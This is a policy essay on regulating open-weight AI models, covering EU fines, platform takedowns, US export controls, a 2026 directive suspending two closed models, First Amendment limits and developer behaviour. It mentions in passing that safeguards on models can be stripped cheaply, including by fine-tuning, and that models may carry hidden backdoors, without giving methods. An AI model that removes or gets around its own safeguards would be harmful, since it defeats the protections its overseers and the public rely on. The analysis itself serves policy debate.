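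European businesses would have good reason to heed the warning, though a criminal with a saved copy of the model would not. National authorities can act against dangerous products built on the model. Gomes adds that companies deploying modified models can face claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Platforms and cloud companies

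A platform can take down a model's page within minutes, but a popular model spreads quickly. Hugging Face users downloaded gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. At that rate, a takedown after one week would come after about 700,000 downloads, including repeated and automated ones. Modified copies have their own pages, so removing the original Qwen models would leave more than 150,000 derivatives online until someone traced and removed those too.

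The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a service that knowingly leaves such content online can become liable for it. It is unclear whether weights become illegal content because their developer skipped an evaluation. In the United States, Lawfare describes a debate in summer 2026 that included whether to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Liability would make platforms more careful, but a platform with 3 million models can't test them all and would probably protect itself by removing whole categories, including many harmless models.

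The larger a model is, the more its users depend on cloud companies to run it. Compressed to 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own that many chips, so most would lose access if the main hosting services dropped the model. gpt-oss-120b needs only one such chip, so its users could keep running it themselves.

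An attacker could still run Kimi K3 on 18 rented general-purpose chips. At Heim's price of $1.80 an hour each, they would cost about $32 an hour, and the cloud company wouldn't normally know which model was running. Removing a model from hosting services therefore affects ordinary users more than determined attackers.

### Government buyers and Chinese models

A government can refuse to buy products built on a model even if it can't restrict the model itself. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended using this power against Chinese models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which many small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

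The chairs think models could be harder to remove than network equipment. A company can download a model, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from, and replacing it can take months. They studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In an earlier letter to DoorDash, published as the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that Chinese models can cost American companies less and allow more customisation.

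*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, set a provenance standard for models, and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list would depend on suppliers knowing each model's origin, but fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name a parent model.

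These recommendations are not law. Some government departments already ban Chinese models, but private companies are allowed to use them, according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan under discussion to make companies disclose that they use such models.

A ban by country is easy to understand but ignores whether a model has been audited. It would exclude a Chinese model that had passed a thorough tampering test and allow an American model that nobody had tested. The chairs reply that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This concern is fair, especially about hidden backdoors, and may justify a ban for a power grid or a military contractor. For less sensitive work, governments could require independent audits of all models, whatever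 their origin, which would give developers in every country a reason to test.

### The June 2026 directive on two closed models

Export controls can cut off access to a model that a company runs on its own servers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

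Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and concluded that it revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details that outsiders could weigh against it. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored access to Fable.

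The legal basis was doubtful. US export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a hosted model is probably not a release, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had itself said that potential access to technology isn't a release, and had classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

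The government could argue that users might copy the model's abilities through distillation. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though experts can sometimes recover the source code from it. The letter also relied on a provision about military-intelligence users from certain countries, yet it restricted nearly all foreigners. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

Despite these doubts, the directive, a single letter to one company, immediately cut off a model that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

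### Why export control fails for published weights

According to Harvard Law Review, giving access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the architecture together are the whole working model. A company that sent private weights abroad could therefore need a licence. But under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, unclassified technology or software falls outside the export regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. An ordinary open-weight release meets that condition.

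The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models but not published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework.

The government could narrow the exemption for published material. It has already done so for certain files used to make guns with computer-controlled machines. Those files remain under export control even after someone posts them online. A similar rule for weights could require American developers to get a licence before uploading them. This would influence law-abiding companies, but licensing would do little to control the weights once a copy was abroad.

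Another objection, published in Just Security, is that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open access and still do little about misuse inside the United States.

The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign companies. It can stop an American company from selling chips to Z.AI, which is on the list, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading Z.AI's models. As of October, the United States had not added Chinese open-weight developers to the list over accusations of distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models at the right chokepoints, of which chips are the most obvious.

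### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", where officials block speech before anyone hears it. Requiring a licence to publish weights could be a prior restraint if weights are speech, but lawyers disagree about whether they are.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues for broad First Amendment protection because people have a right to receive information, whatever its source, and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even so, they classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

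An older dispute over encryption gives some support to both sides. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's encryption code was speech and that the government's export licensing scheme for it lacked adequate safeguards. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling isn't binding. A court could also reasonably treat weights differently from source code, because programmers read and discuss source code, while nobody can read a trillion weights and understand what they express.

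*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends designing any licensing system with First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems prudent, since a court could otherwise strike down the whole system after companies had spent years adapting to it.

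The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Applied to weights, that decision and later ones would suggest four safeguards:

- The law would define precisely which test results justify refusing a licence.
- The agency would have a short, fixed deadline.
- To block a release for longer, the agency would have to go to court and prove its case.
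- The court would have to decide quickly.

For example, a developer might submit its weights and test records, and the agency might have, say, 30 days to approve them or ask a judge to stop the release. If the agency did neither, the developer could publish. The June directive, by contrast, came without warning, set no end date according to Anthropic, and left the affected parties to go to court themselves.

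However, the safeguards would make testing harder. A full tampering test may need more time than a court would allow, and there is no agreed score at which an open-weight model becomes too dangerous to publish. An agency that couldn't explain its limit in advance would probably lose in court.

Replacing audits with public transparency reports would not entirely avoid the constitutional problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test case.

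### Publishers abroad

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights. An American licensing law would not stop a developer in Hangzhou from uploading a model in China. It could apply to American platforms that carried the model and American companies that used it, but those companies' foreign competitors could still download it elsewhere.

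The EU has authority over foreign developers that supply models to its market, but it may have difficulty collecting fines from them. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could in principle owe 30% of it. That would be a serious threat to a company with European customers or property, but a developer with neither could ignore the fine and leave its weights online.

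Foreign governments can also limit the supply of open models. The House chairs cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, American and European businesses might lose access to new models for reasons unrelated to any audit, though they could keep the versions they had already downloaded.

### What developers have actually done

Companies have changed their releases in several ways, but their stated reasons do not include compute thresholds or compulsory audits:

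| Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tested hostile modifications before publishing gpt-oss in 2025 | Its own safety policy |
| Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026 | Its own safety evaluation |
| Moonshot removed hacking material while training Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026 | To avoid extending the limits of hacking ability through open weights |
| Meta withheld the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from the EU in 2024 | Unpredictable European regulation |

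Meta's Llama 3.2 release is the best documented example of regulation affecting where a developer publishes. Its licence does not grant rights to the multimodal models to people living in the EU or companies based there. This shows that a developer may leave Europe out instead of waiting for regulators to settle a question. But the dispute was mainly about data protection law, not the AI Act's compute thresholds, so it doesn't show how developers will react to audits.

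Commercial interests can favour either looser or stricter licences. The House chairs say some new Chinese model licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. That term can disqualify a model from the EU's open-source exemption, so the developers may have accepted more duties in the EU to earn more money.

Amazon, by contrast, published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Eleven days earlier, the House chairs had complained in their report that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative, but a model takes much longer than that to develop, so the report can't have prompted the project.

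### What the rules might make developers do

The effects of most compute and audit rules can still only be predicted, because the EU has been able to fine developers only since August and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028.

**Small developers could stop publishing** if every model needed an expensive test. Suppose a thorough tampering test costs $1 million, the least that OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend on computing. Using Heim's estimates of training costs, the test would add:

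| Training compute | Cost of the final training run | Test cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 100% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | 10% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 1% |

These figures leave out research, data and staff, so the true shares would be lower. They still show why the same test could be routine for Amazon and impossible for a university. A cheap preliminary test could pick out the few small models that need the full test.

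**Developers near a threshold could train slightly less.** A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could cut its training data by 5% and avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk, which applies above 10^25 FLOP. A company planning five times that much compute would have to cut far more, and probably wouldn't. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used 3% less pre-training compute than the threshold, but one model isn't evidence of avoidance. Researchers could test for avoidance by checking whether, across many models, unusually many fall just below the threshold and unusually few just above it, but too few developers publish compute figures so far.

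Some developers could keep their weights private. The American state laws give them little reason to, since the same duties apply whether or not they release the weights. In the EU, open-weight developers have lighter duties for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, they have the same duties as closed developers but fewer ways to meet them, because they can't monitor users or withdraw the model. The incentive to withhold weights is therefore strongest for the most powerful models. Whether withholding them is a harm or a sign that the rules are working depends on what those models can do.

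**Releases could take longer.** If the best open models trail closed ones by four to ten months, a 30-day review would equal between a tenth and a quarter of that gap. A company could lose customers if a rival published first. The delay would also give software companies and hospitals another month to prepare, a benefit that a simple estimate of compliance costs would leave out.

Developers could remove dangerous abilities, as Moonshot tried to do. An audit requirement would give them a reason to remove these abilities during training, which may make the removal harder to reverse. It could also lead them to remove the abilities the auditor tests for and leave related ones intact, so auditors would need to vary their tests.

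Moving the upload to another country wouldn't exempt a model that the developer still supplied in Europe. Developers are more likely to respond with a licence that excludes Europeans, like Meta's. European companies that used the model anyway could then inherit the provider's duties, often with less information about how the developer trained it.

### The July letter

In July 2026, after US officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia organised a letter against broad limits on open weights. According to Lawfare, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed it. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer that had not (Masnick, 2026).

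Anthropic said it opposed a ban on open-weight models, but Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people run open models on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them.

The campaign continued into December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they benefit many industries, partly by lowering AI costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House chairs also recommended an American open-weight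 initiative, so even the harshest critics of Chinese models aren't calling for an end to open weights.

### Should release depend on an audit?

People who want an audit before release point out that publication is irreversible. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model more widely only as they gather credible evidence that its risks are manageable. They warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because the models are improving quickly. They also doubt that licence terms can replace testing. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its open models for military purposes.

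The House chairs give an example of how quickly open-weight models can catch up with closed ones. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairs say someone could remove the open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The developer competes with Z.AI, but the US standards agency, NIST, found Z.AI's model to be the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks.

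An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. The July campaign tended to treat a ban and compulsory risk reduction as one question, but a developer can object to a ban and still accept a compulsory test.

Critics usually reply that such a test would constrain careful developers but not others. It would also take time and money even when a model adds little to what people can already download. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public, blocking a weaker American model for having the same hacking skills would achieve almost nothing. A sensible audit rule would therefore have to consider marginal risk, including how repeated small increases add up.

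### Does restriction push the risk out of sight?

Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will get the models through informal channels or from providers that regulators can't inspect. Restriction could then leave regulators knowing less than before. He cites the smuggling of restricted chips and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools.

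It could also increase dependence on a few companies. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips commonly used for AI. He also cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters and China about 15%. For a government or university elsewhere, an open model may be the only powerful AI it can run on its own machines. An article in Just Security adds that shutting down American open-weight work wouldn't slow China's progress and would lead much of the world to use Chinese models.

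These arguments are strong against a ban but weaker against testing. A health ministry in a poor country can still use a model that arrives a month later with a good audit, and it may trust the model more. Neither the chip smuggling nor the Gartner survey directly shows what would happen if developers had to test open models before release. Concentration remains a serious concern if only large companies can afford the tests, which is a reason for governments to fund testing for small developers.

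Gomes also points out that closed models can be tampered with. He cites researchers who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than 20 cents. But a company that discovers such an attack can still change the service or close the account.

### Would defence be a better use of the money?

Others would put less effort into controlling models and more into protecting what attackers target. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive AI tools can spread widely. It also recommends abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and recognising that companies providing access to models are often well placed to prevent misuse.

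Unlike every measure in the first table, defence doesn't depend on finding the attacker's copy of the model. A bank that fixes a software flaw is protected from attacks that exploit it, whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese model or no AI at all. Better screening of DNA orders would help against a person who had learned biology from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Countries can also start improving their defences without waiting for China or the United States to agree on audits.

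Defenders have to protect many systems, and some defenders move slowly. The House chairs describe a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These institutions had more money for security than most hospitals or town councils do. Biological defences can take even longer, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes months or years.

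Testing models before release can make defensive spending more effective by showing defenders what to prepare for. If an evaluator finds that an open model is unusually good at attacking a particular kind of software, the developer could delay the upload while the software's makers fix the flaws and customers install the updates. The delay would need a fixed limit, because American courts would require one and because another developer might publish a similar model in the meantime.
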